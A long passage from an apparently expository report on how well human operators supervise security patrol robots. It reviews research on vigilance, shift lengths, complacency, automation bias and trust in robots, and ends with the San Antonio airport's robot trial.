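People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. This low-prevalence effect differs from inattentional blindness, in which people miss things they are not searching for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it with a simulated luggage-screening task, whose results Näsholm and colleagues summarise. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

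Evidence from real checkpoints is harder to interpret. In 2006, baggage screeners at Newark airport failed 20 of 22 tests by undercover agents, according to See. The rarity of weapons at checkpoints may have contributed to the failures. But the agents had also hidden the bombs and guns under water bottles, clothing and a bandage, so even a screener who expected a weapon might have missed some.

The low-prevalence effect matters for robot operators even if they look at video only after an alert. In the earlier example, fewer than 2 percent of unfiltered alerts are real, which is close to the rarest condition in the luggage experiment. The cry-wolf effect means that an operator may not open the video. With the low-prevalence effect, the operator opens it, sees what looks like an empty car park for the two-hundredth time and closes it before noticing the man beside the truck.

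The luggage figures can be used to estimate roughly how this affects a site. Suppose operators miss 30 percent of the real events among unfiltered alerts. The software detects 95 percent of events, so operators recognise 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67 percent. With the filter from the earlier example, only 86 percent of real events reach the operator, but 28 percent of the alerts are real. Even if operators then miss 16 percent, as in the condition with one target in ten, they recognise 0.86 × 0.84, or about 72 percent. The filter would therefore improve security overall, although operators would never see alerts for some intruders.

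Those exact percentages may not hold for video of a car park, where a moving person may be easier to spot than a gun in a bag. But the calculation shows that the number of false alarms affects how well operators judge real alarms, as well as whether they answer them. It also supports using staged test events, which make real-looking targets less rare.

### Where the 20-minute advice comes from

ProtectUK's *Tactic IB5* (2023), a page of British police advice, recommends that CCTV operators watch for 20 minutes and then take a break, so that they can stay vigilant when they return. It does not give a length for the break or cite a study for the 20-minute figure. The page's title calls for monitoring CCTV "at all times", which a single operator cannot do while taking breaks.

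ProtectUK refers readers to *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a best-practice guide that covers vigilance tasks, workload and shift patterns, among other topics. The guide is from CPNI, a government agency that has since become the National Protective Security Authority.

The figure is older than the police advice. In the Dutch literature review *Human Factors of CCTV*, Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012) credit it to a 2006 conference paper by the ergonomists Wood and Clarke. Drawing on work in British rail and traffic control, Wood and Clarke recommended 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests. They also mentioned other limits, and Schreibers and colleagues add one from the international standard for control centres.

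| Type of work | Suggested limit | Break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCTV monitoring, according to Wood and Clarke | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Inspecting level crossings, according to Wood and Clarke | Less than 5 minutes | Not given |
| General surveillance, according to sources cited by Wood and Clarke | 3 hours at a stretch, 6 hours a day | Not given |
| Screen work, according to the control-centre standard | 50 to 60 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |

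These limits differ enough to show that 20 minutes is not a natural threshold. They conflict less than they appear to, though, because the three hours could include short rests and the control-centre standard seems to rely on health advice for office screen work.

In the laboratory research that See cites, performance stops declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and half of the decline has happened by the fifteenth minute. A break at 20 minutes would therefore come after most of the decline, though it might still restore attention for the next block. Donald's thesis summarises the research as showing that performance decreases "from 20 to 35 minutes", which could be misread as meaning that the decline starts at 20 minutes. The thesis also mentions a claim that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes, but the claim is anecdotal, and nobody had linked the drift to how many events operators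 detect.

Schreibers and colleagues found only one source of useful field experiments on CCTV, the British projects by Wood and colleagues, and considered it too little to generalise from. The 90-minute experiment, in which specialists improved after an hour, is another reason to doubt that one limit suits everybody.

So a 20-minute limit is a sensible precaution for continuous watching, though the evidence for that exact number is weak. If operators take five minutes off in every 25, an employer needs five of them to keep four posts staffed all the time. A half-hour robot patrol like those at the Caltrans yard would run ten minutes past the limit, so another operator would have to take over the feed partway through. Operators who only open video after an alert rarely watch for 20 minutes at a time, so the limit does little for them.

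### Nights and 12-hour shifts

Robots do much of their patrolling at night, when their operators would normally be asleep. The most relevant evidence on night work comes from NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. In 1995, Pigeau and colleagues studied operators who identified aircraft entering Canadian airspace. The researchers inserted simulated tracks that looked exactly like real aircraft into the live display, so they knew what the operators should have detected.

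Air-defence operators' performance did not decline overall with time on task, but those on the shift from midnight to 7 a.m. did get worse as they watched. Night work and time on watch therefore seem to worsen each other's effects, so a watch that causes no trouble at 2 p.m. may be too long at 4 a.m. This evidence is stronger than that from most laboratory studies because the operators were doing their own jobs on their own equipment. Their work involves searching a display, so the result applies most directly to robot operators who watch video continuously.

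Even short shifts seem to reduce attention. Van Leeuwen and colleagues put 30 ships' bridge officers in a realistic simulator for eight days. The officers worked four hours and rested for eight, twice a day, a common pattern at sea. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention at the end of every watch than at the beginning. The researchers measured this with a separate vigilance task, so we don't know how many ships the officers would have overlooked. But a 12-hour shift at a remote centre is three times as long as these watches.

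CPNI's guide acknowledges that 12-hour shifts are common but warns that they "may represent a greater risk to health and performance than eight-hour shifts". It lists higher perceived workload, fatigue and stress, as well as more errors and accidents. A company writing in Intersec (2020), a security magazine, quoted this passage and said that it supported the company's experience. The claim is plausible, but it also helps promote the company.

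Twelve-hour shifts have practical advantages. Two people can cover a post for a day instead of three, with two handovers instead of three. At each handover, the new operator has to learn which robots have been causing trouble and which contractors are still on site, and some of that can get lost. The limit of six hours of CCTV work a day would require four people per post unless operators spent the rest of their shifts on other work.

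Limiting hours is also not enough by itself. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, notes that simple limits don't account for differences in workload and working conditions, and suggests asking staff whether their shift pattern keeps fatigue under control. Eight hours of alerts during a storm could easily be more tiring than 12 quiet hours. Operators in a remote centre, unlike those in a guardhouse, need not be near the robots, so people in a distant time zone could supervise night patrols during their own working day.

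### Waiting for an alert

None of these experiments on attention used professional robot operators. How well the findings transfer depends on what operators do while they wait.

The vigilance decrement probably has little effect on whether an operator notices an alert that chimes and flashes. People detect sounds faster and more reliably than sights, and their performance with sounds declines less over time, according to See. Signals that people can both hear and see work better still. But if the employer also expects operators to glance at the feeds and catch what the software misses, their task resembles Mackworth's experiment, in which people watched a clock for the occasional jump that took the pointer too far, except that operators have eight feeds to watch instead of one clock.

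Monitoring by exception also depends on operators acting on the alerts they notice. In 2012, three protesters broke into a storage site for enriched uranium in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and caused $70,000 in damage. They set off alarms in the central system that the guards were watching, but nobody detected the breach for more than two hours. See lists this as a failure of vigilance, but the cry-wolf effect could explain it just as well, because the system had raised its alarms and people still had to act on them.

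Fatigue affects operators almost as much when alerts prompt them to look. The operator still has to work out which site the alert comes from, where the robot is facing and who is allowed to be there, then decide whether to wake a customer. An alert sound does not make these tasks easier for someone who has been awake for 18 hours. The low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, also applies, and it may be strongest at the quiet sites that employers consider easiest to supervise.

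The effect of a long wait on a rested operator is less certain. The CCTV participants had something to watch for the whole 90 minutes, and Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had at least seven events in each half-hour. Neither group had to respond within seconds to a possible burglary after two hours in which nothing happened. Boredom could slow that first response, and so could complacency, which has more to do with trust in the robot than with tiredness.

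Remote centres could use their alert logs to investigate why operators' responses slow down. If responses are slowest after long gaps between alerts, boredom or complacency is the likelier cause. If they are slowest after busy spells, operators may be running out of attention. Responses that get slower towards the end of the shift in both situations suggest fatigue. Centres would need to compare operators who start at different times, because otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of long hours from that of the time of day.

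## Why operators defer to the robot

An operator can be rested, have few false alarms to deal with, and still overlook an intruder because the robot did not report one. Psychologists use two overlapping terms for this. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. An operator who leaves a video feed closed for two hours because the robot has sent no alerts may be complacent. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, because its output replaces one's own check. An operator shows this bias by opening a video, reading the label "employee" and closing it without looking for a badge.

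No published experiment seems to have measured either in people who supervise security robots. The evidence comes from flight simulators, nuclear control rooms, software development and a student dormitory.

### How little checking pays

In the earlier example, a robot's software misses one real event every ten shifts on average. An operator who watched that robot's video constantly and overlooked nothing would catch a missed event about once every two weeks. An operator who watched a tenth of the time would catch one every 100 shifts, or about five months of full-time work. Having eight robots doesn't change this much, because the operator can look closely at only one feed at a time.

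Each check takes time, but skipping one almost never has a visible consequence. If an intruder looks around and leaves without taking anything, nobody may ever know. If cable is missing on Monday, the employer may not be able to tell which shift let the thief in. So in the operator's experience, skipped checks seem not to matter, and usually they don't.

People who use AI at work describe something similar. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One had checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some knew they were cutting corners and thought the task was not worth more effort. Others noticed their lapse only when something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article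 that did not exist.

Checking the system less is often sensible. It becomes complacency only when the system makes more errors than the operator's level of checking allows for, and operators can't tell when that happens if they never hear about what the system missed.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, 40 participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

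In the experiment, participants monitored four gauges, which went wrong 16 times in total in each ten-minute block. The automation normally detected and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. A remote operator faces much the same problem when the robot's status is shown as normal but the gate behind it is open.

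For one group, the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 faults for half of the participants and nine for the other half. For another group, it alternated between catching 14 and catching nine every ten minutes. The experimenters told all the participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but also asked them to focus on steering and fuel.

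After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80 percent of its misses, while those whose automation was constant in reliability caught far fewer. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the averages as 82 percent for the variable group and 33 percent for the constant group. The difference was clear after about 20 minutes.

Automation with constant reliability led to poor monitoring even when it caught only nine faults in 16. Those participants had seven chances in every block to see it fail, yet did no better than those who had two, so rare failures can't be the whole explanation. The researchers based their prediction on the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. By this account,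 automation whose reliability changes every ten minutes prevents people from forming a fixed view. The results fit this idea, but nobody measured what the participants believed, and a sudden run of misses may simply have reminded them to look at the gauges.

A rough calculation with the review's averages suggests that a person and automation together can detect more faults when the automation's reliability alternates, even if the automation itself catches fewer. Constant automation that catches 14 of 16 faults, with a person who catches 33 percent of the rest, detects about 92 percent in total. Alternating automation catches only 72 percent on average, but with a person who catches 82 percent of the rest, the total is about 95 percent. This doesn't justify making a security robot erratic, because these participants had between two and seven misses to find every ten minutes, while a patrol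 operator may have one in ten shifts.

Participants detected failures very well when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability was constant. So they could see the failures but did not look often enough when they had other work. Remote operators usually have other work, because they drive one robot while several more are on patrol.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who monitored a complex system alongside other tasks, and among those who only watched a simple display, more caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the complex system did equally well early and late. Competing tasks can explain the decline in the busy group, but the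 decline with the simple display looks more like an ordinary vigilance decrement.

### Where the attention goes

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and automation bias to the same process. When several tasks compete for people's attention, they shift it away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They may then stop looking at the underlying information, or look at it without taking it in because the machine has already supplied an answer. An operator who opens the video may therefore still not have checked the alert.

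The resulting errors take two forms. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system raised no alert, such as when the operator overlooks a man behind a parked truck because the software didn't flag him. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, such as by ignoring an intruder whom the software has labelled as a cleaner. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias.

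Their account also includes feedback. Each shift in which the operator leaves the robot alone and nothing bad happens encourages less checking on the next, while a failure that the operator notices encourages more. How quickly checking declines depends on the system's reliability and consistency, the workload and the operator's attitude to technology.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. Someone who checks each of eight feeds as often as they should will still sometimes be looking at a different feed when a failure occurs. To show complacency, researchers need to measure how often people check and compare that with a reasonable rate.

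This is a good objection, and an employer should remember it before blaming an operator who missed an intruder while freeing another robot from a doorway. But the 1993 result mostly holds up. Averaged over each group, the constant and alternating automation were equally reliable, and participants who caught more failures did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the others could apparently have checked more with little harm to those tasks.

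### Why two monitors do not simply add up

Employers often regard the operator as a second layer of protection behind the robot. If the two detect events independently, the share they catch between them is

joint detection = 1 − (1 − robot's detection rate) × (1 − person's detection rate)

Using the earlier detection rates of 90 percent for the robot and 50 percent for the person, the two together detect 95 percent. If the person comes to rely on the robot and their own rate falls to 10 percent, the combined rate drops to 91 percent, only one percentage point better than the robot alone.

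The formula also assumes the site responds to anything either of them reports. Under monitoring by exception, the two rates multiply instead, as with the successive checks at Citizens Bank. The last row of the table combines both arrangements.

| What the person does | Calculation | Real events that reach the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watches independently and notices half of all events | 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 | 95 percent |
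| Watches independently but notices only a tenth | 1 − 0.10 × 0.90 | 91 percent |
| Sees only alerts and confirms 95 percent of the true ones | 0.90 × 0.95 | 85.5 percent |
| Confirms 95 percent of true alerts and notices half of what the robot misses | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 | 90.5 percent |

In the third row, the robot and the person together catch fewer events than the robot would alone. The person may still be worth having, because they stop most false alarms from reaching the guard. But an employer should not rely on them to catch intruders the robot misses.

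Deference can also cancel most of the benefit of a better robot. Suppose a software update raises the robot's detection rate from 90 to 95 percent, and the operator notices the improvement and goes from catching half of all events to catching a tenth. Together they now catch 95.5 percent of events, up from 95 percent, although the robot misses half as many as before. If the update had raised the robot's rate to only 94 percent, the pair would have caught slightly fewer events than before the update.

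Even an attentive operator is rarely independent of the robot, because both depend on the same camera. Rain on the lens, a dark corner or a badly chosen route will hide an intruder from both. Suppose the robot catches 90 percent of events and the operator catches half of all events but only a fifth of those the robot misses. Together they catch 92 percent, rather than the 95 percent they would catch if their errors were independent. A guard on foot or a separate fixed camera would add more, since either can catch what the robot's camera misses.

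### Does more automation make failures harder to catch?

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that people generally performed better and had less work with more automation, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation coped worse and understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

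Patrol software is analysing information when it labels a figure at the fence, but it is choosing what to do when it decides whether anybody needs to know about the figure. Cobalt AI's alarm handler already makes that decision for most events. If the meta-analysis applies to security work, operators would find it hardest to notice the failures of products like this one.

Reviews often repeat this trade-off as if it were settled. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 52 papers for their implications for office work, mentions it in one sentence and discusses no contrary evidence. But Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning found no such trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues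 replied in 2020 that the nuclear study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

The laboratory results are probably the better guide to a remote centre. Nuclear operators work in crews, train for years and practise emergencies regularly, while Cobalt's specialists get a week of training before they learn on the job, which makes them more like laboratory participants. The results are less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because most participants had used the automation for a few hours at most, and nobody knows how large the effect is after a year of night shifts.

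Operators do not always defer to capable automation. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was much better than they were, and intervened more often than necessary. An operator who did this on a patrol would keep taking control of robots that did not need help.

### What a visible failure does

If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about feedback, an operator who sees the robot fail should check it more carefully for a while. An October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some evidence on how long that lasts, although it was about programming rather than security robots.

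After their interviews, the researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

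Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for instance, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. The output might well look fine if they reran the supplied example, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the balance was not zero. Five times, participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but did not recognise it.

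Security operators can make the same mistake. An operator who checks a robot's clip by replaying it three times still won't see a man standing outside the frame, whereas turning the camera would show him.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The 11 cases came from six people, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Overall, participants did about as well on hidden defects that came after a visible failure (40 percent) as on those that came before it (39 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

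Feedback on hidden mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice could explain some of the increase. The participants' confidence hardly changed.

The task was very different from patrol work. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than an operator with a reliable robot. They oversaw one agent at a time and could take as long as they wanted. On average, they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An intruder, unlike a defect in code, can leave during those extra five minutes. The study is most relevant to an operator who has opened an alert and is deciding whether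 to believe the software's label.

### When automated checks replace practice

People who stop checking for themselves may also get worse at it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how this could happen even if nobody is careless.

In their model, an organisation has an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. Its staff lose part of their skill in each period and regain some through practice and training:

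next period's skill = share that survives × current skill + new skill from practice and training

Practice costs money because people work more slowly than the machine. While the machine is working properly, a skilled person adds less if it is very good than if it is mediocre. The organisation therefore saves money by cutting practice as the machine improves, and this can be the right decision if its only goal is the lowest expected cost.

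Gan and Gan compare a weaker and a stronger checker in a simulation. While the checker works, the organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors with the stronger one and 86.8 percent with the weaker one. If the checker then fails after a long spell without trouble, staff who had the stronger one initially detect only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent for staff who had the weaker one. Retraining starts immediately, and after ten periods the gap is down to six percentage points.

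These results come from a model with invented settings, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is. Over a long history of working and disrupted periods, the organisation with the stronger checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15 percent for the organisation with the weaker one. But the misses of the organisation with the stronger checker are concentrated in the periods when that checker is down, and an intruder might choose those periods or even cause them.

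Promising to retrain staff after a failure does not solve this. Suppose staff keep 90 percent of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at or above the minimum skill level throughout the wait, they need 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum on the day the checker fails.

Some evidence from real work suggests that people's skills decline when they rely on AI. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI to help find these growths, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Differences between the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of that fall. Simulator research found that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than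 the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Remote operators might similarly stay good at driving a robot through a doorway while getting worse at judging whether the person beside the door should be there.

Alert-filtering software could have this effect at a remote centre. In the earlier example, a filter reduced the alerts an operator saw over 100 shifts from 10,200 to about 600. Most of the alerts it removed were false, but they showed the operator what normal activity at the site looks like, such as when the cleaners arrive and which door the caterers use. Somebody hired after the filter was installed would not have seen much of this. If the filter failed, that person would have to judge 17 times as many alerts.

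### A robot at the dormitory door

People on site, who have had no training in supervising a robot, may also defer to one. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether residents would let an unknown robot into two Harvard University dormitories. Residents needed a card to get in, and signs at the doors discouraged them from admitting others. Less than a week before the study, students had received an email warning about thieves who followed people inside.

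The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research machine, and a hidden operator controlled it. As people approached the door, it asked in a synthetic voice to be let in. In another version, it stood inside and asked to be let out. In a third, it had a transparent box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. The study included 108 people, alone or in groups of two to five, in 72 trials.

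| What the robot asked for | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise had a large and statistically significant effect, mostly on people who were alone. Groups were much more willing than individuals to admit the plain robot. In one group, someone asked whether the robot had a swipe card. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in. People were not significantly more willing to let the robot out than in, but with so few trials, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

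Booth and colleagues count every decision to let the robot in as overtrust, meaning an unfounded belief that the robot is neither deceptive nor dangerous. People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38), so trust seems to have played a part. But one participant let the robot in just to post the video on Snapchat, and others may have held the door out of habit. The experiment also had no human stranger for comparison. In a US government test in 1999, undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people may trust robots no more than they trust each other.

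In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that these participants may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. Their rate of helping was not significantly different from that of other participants. The interviewers also seem to have asked mainly those who helped about their concerns, which would make helpers more likely to mention a bomb. The suggested explanation is still relevant to workplaces, where an employee who sees a patrol robot beside an open gate could reasonably assume that it has reported the gate and that somebody is on the way.

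People may follow an official-looking robot even after seeing it perform badly. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a simulated emergency, although it had previously led some of them along an obviously roundabout route. Several said they followed it because of its lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". Security robots often have similar markings, and an intruder could copy them. In another experiment, though, a home robot asked people to do strange things, such as throwing away private letters, and they were less willing to do those that could not be undone.

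Most participants in the dormitory study were students who had probably never encountered a delivery robot, so curiosity may explain much of their behaviour. Employees who pass a patrol robot every morning would be less curious about it but more used to seeing it go through doors.

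## Why operators and staff distrust the robot

An operator can also trust a robot too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in a given situation. An operator is right to distrust a robot and take over every time at a doorway where it often gets stuck, but doing the same at a doorway it has passed a thousand times without trouble wastes attention that other robots need. If needless takeovers double the share of time each robot needs a person, they halve the basic fan-out.

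Distrust is warranted when the robot has performed poorly on the same task in similar conditions. Guards and other employees may also distrust a robot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as fear of losing their jobs or dislike of being filmed. Those reasons can be sound too, but a better detection rate will not remove them.

Most of the evidence comes from a simulated rescue mission, videos shown to the public, one airport's trial, and interviews with people who had never knowingly encountered a security robot. Little of it comes from people who supervise security robots for a living.

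### How trust falls and recovers

Trust tends to follow a robot's performance, but people differ in how quickly they lose trust when it does badly and regain it when it does well. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 51 volunteers. Each supervised a simulated team of robots that moved in a ring and searched for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. Volunteers set the width of the ring, and a wider ring covered the ground faster but was worse at confirming survivors. They could also earn points by solving subtraction problems. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report.

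The researchers then fitted an equation to these reports:

next level of trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

Performance is the robots' recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on their rate so far. The closer a is to 1, the more slowly trust moves towards a new level. The value of b determines how strongly trust reacts to performance, and c is a constant. Williams and colleagues fitted separate values for bad spells, when the recent rate was below the benchmark, and for good ones. They then grouped people with similar values of a.

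| Group | Share of participants | a, bad spells | a, good spells | b, bad spells | b, good spells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | 59 percent | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 33 percent | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.7 | −4.8 |
| Optimistic | 8 percent | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

The differences in *a* look small but add up, because the model updates trust at every step. If performance stays constant, a pessimist's trust moves halfway to its new level in about 57 steps during a bad spell, but takes about 230 during a good one. An optimist's trust takes about 170 steps during a bad spell and 24 during a good one.

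The ambivalent majority responded about evenly by this measure, but not by the other. Their values of b mean that a shortfall in performance moved their trust 2.7 times as much as an equally large improvement. Taken literally, the pessimists' negative values mean that within a good spell, finding survivors faster lowered their trust. The equation probably does not describe the pessimists' reactions very well.

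The group sizes also deserve caution. The percentages fit groups of 29, 16 and 4, which total 49 people rather than 51, so the "optimistic" group has about four members. The researchers chose three groups because using more produced groups with only one member. The experiment is decent evidence that people differ, but it doesn't show that a third of an employer's operators will be pessimists.

Even so, the differences are a problem for any single training or interface policy. With everyone pooled, b is 13.6 in bad spells and 11.1 in good ones, so the average person looks almost even-handed. Suppose a remote centre trains for this average person by showing all new operators some robot failures to discourage complacency. An optimist may soon be as trusting as before, while a pessimist may still be taking over unnecessarily weeks later. A screen that lists the robot's recent successes could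 help the pessimist but encourage the optimist to stop checking. Williams and colleagues tested neither policy, so these effects are inferred from their results.

The group models did make smaller worst-case errors than the pooled model when predicting trust in a second session. For pessimists and optimists, they even did better than models fitted to each individual. The researchers think the individual models fit the first session too closely to predict the second, in which people responded differently. A remote centre that labelled an operator a pessimist after one shift could easily make the same mistake.

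Slow recovery of trust can also be reasonable. Suppose a robot has been failing at a doorway and the vendor says an update has fixed it. A robot that still failed 2 percent of the time would have a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 times in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent, the operator would need to see about 300 successful crossings in a row, which would take a month at ten crossings a night.

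Distrust can also persist because it keeps the operator from seeing evidence against it. An operator who always drives the robot through the doorway never finds out whether it would have managed alone. Much of a patrol robot's good work also doesn't show on the screen. The volunteers in the rescue simulation could see how many survivors the robots had found, which probably helped their trust recover.

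### Videos of a robot guard

Most of the experiments on security robots involve a robot that can use force. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) showed 200 people a two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The researchers recruited the viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the video, the robot checks two men's badges and lets them in. It refuses a third man, who looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. After a final warning, the robot flashes a high-intensity strobe light at him, and he covers his eyes and moves away. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

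Viewers rated their trust using ten statements, such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". They also rated the robot's ability, its benevolence (whether it cares about people's welfare) and its integrity (whether it has good and stable values). These three qualities come from management research on why people trust each other.

| Average rating | Women | Men | Effect size (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
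| Trust | 3.89 | 3.39 | 0.16 |
| Ability | 4.73 | 4.30 | 0.14 |
| Benevolence | 3.11 | 2.62 | 0.15 |
| Integrity | 4.18 | 3.99 | Not significant |

The differences between women and men are small. An r of 0.16 means gender accounts for roughly 3 percent of the variation in trust. All the actors were men and the robot had a male voice, so men may have found it easier to imagine being the target. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mentions another study that found no significant effect of gender on trust in security robots.

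Both women and men rated the robot's ability above the midpoint of 4 on a seven-point scale, but its benevolence well below 4. So people can consider a robot competent and still doubt that it will treat them well.

Viewers' desire to use the robot also varied with where it would work. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.46 for a military installation, 3.06 for a government building, 2.40 for a hospital and 2.00 for their own home. Based on the reported test statistic, the gap between military and public uses is about 0.9 standard deviations, much larger than the gap between women and men. The list did not include an ordinary office or warehouse.

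*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), which Lyons also co-wrote, reports an experiment in which 320 people watched a similar video. It varied whether the robot was reliable and what viewers learned about its social intent, in eight combinations. Reliability affected both trust in the robot and ratings of its trustworthiness. Stated intent affected the trustworthiness ratings. If the groups were equal in size, the test of reliability compared two sets of 160 people. That is enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant effect could still be modest.

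Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, recruited 340 people from the same website and varied the robot's stated intent and how much authority it had to decide for itself. Participants trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. Intent and authority also interacted in several ways, which suggests that intent matters most when the robot has discretion. That makes sense, because a robot's intent makes little difference if it has no choice about what to do. At most workplaces, people decide how to respond, so employees may care more about the intentions of the employer and the remote operator than about the robot's.

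Trust also depends partly on personality. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed 316 people a two-minute video in which the robot used force on one of three visitors. Viewers' agreeableness helped predict their trust, as did the belief that automated systems are nearly perfect and the belief that a single error means a system is flawed. Agreeableness, intellect and the belief in near-perfect automation also helped predict whether viewers wanted such robots in public and military settings. An operator who thinks one error proves a system flawed might stop trusting a robot after its first mistake, though an experiment with a single video can't test that.

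These results apply better to visitors and employees who meet a robot than to trained operators. Gallimore and colleagues cite research in which a person's general tendency to trust mattered most when they had little other information. The viewers watched two minutes of video, while an operator may have worked hundreds of shifts with the same machines. Personality and gender should therefore affect operators' trust less, and the robot's record should affect it more. The finding about reliability probably applies best to operators, since a 2011 meta-analysis also found that performance influenced trust in robots most.

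The viewers also had nothing at stake, and they rated the robot without using it. Some of their distrust may have been a reaction to the strobe, and most workplace patrol robots carry no weapon. The four studies are not very independent, because they share authors and at least three used much the same scene. If viewers found the confused visitor unusually sympathetic, that would have affected their ratings in all three.

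### The San Antonio airport trial

The San Antonio airport trial is a case of justified distrust. In February 2024 the city council voted 7–3 to lease a Knightscope K5 for $21,000 in the first year and $109,000 over five years, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024). Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, told San Antonio Report that people set off door alarms in secured areas every day, often by accident, and that federal rules require a response. The robot was meant to communicate with the airport's command centre so that an official could check the person's badge and clearance.

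This division of work was sensible because the robot only had to reach the door and show a readable badge, and the official would make the decision. KSAT reported that the robot could be in use within a month of the vote, but Knightscope did not announce that the airport had received it until September, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024).

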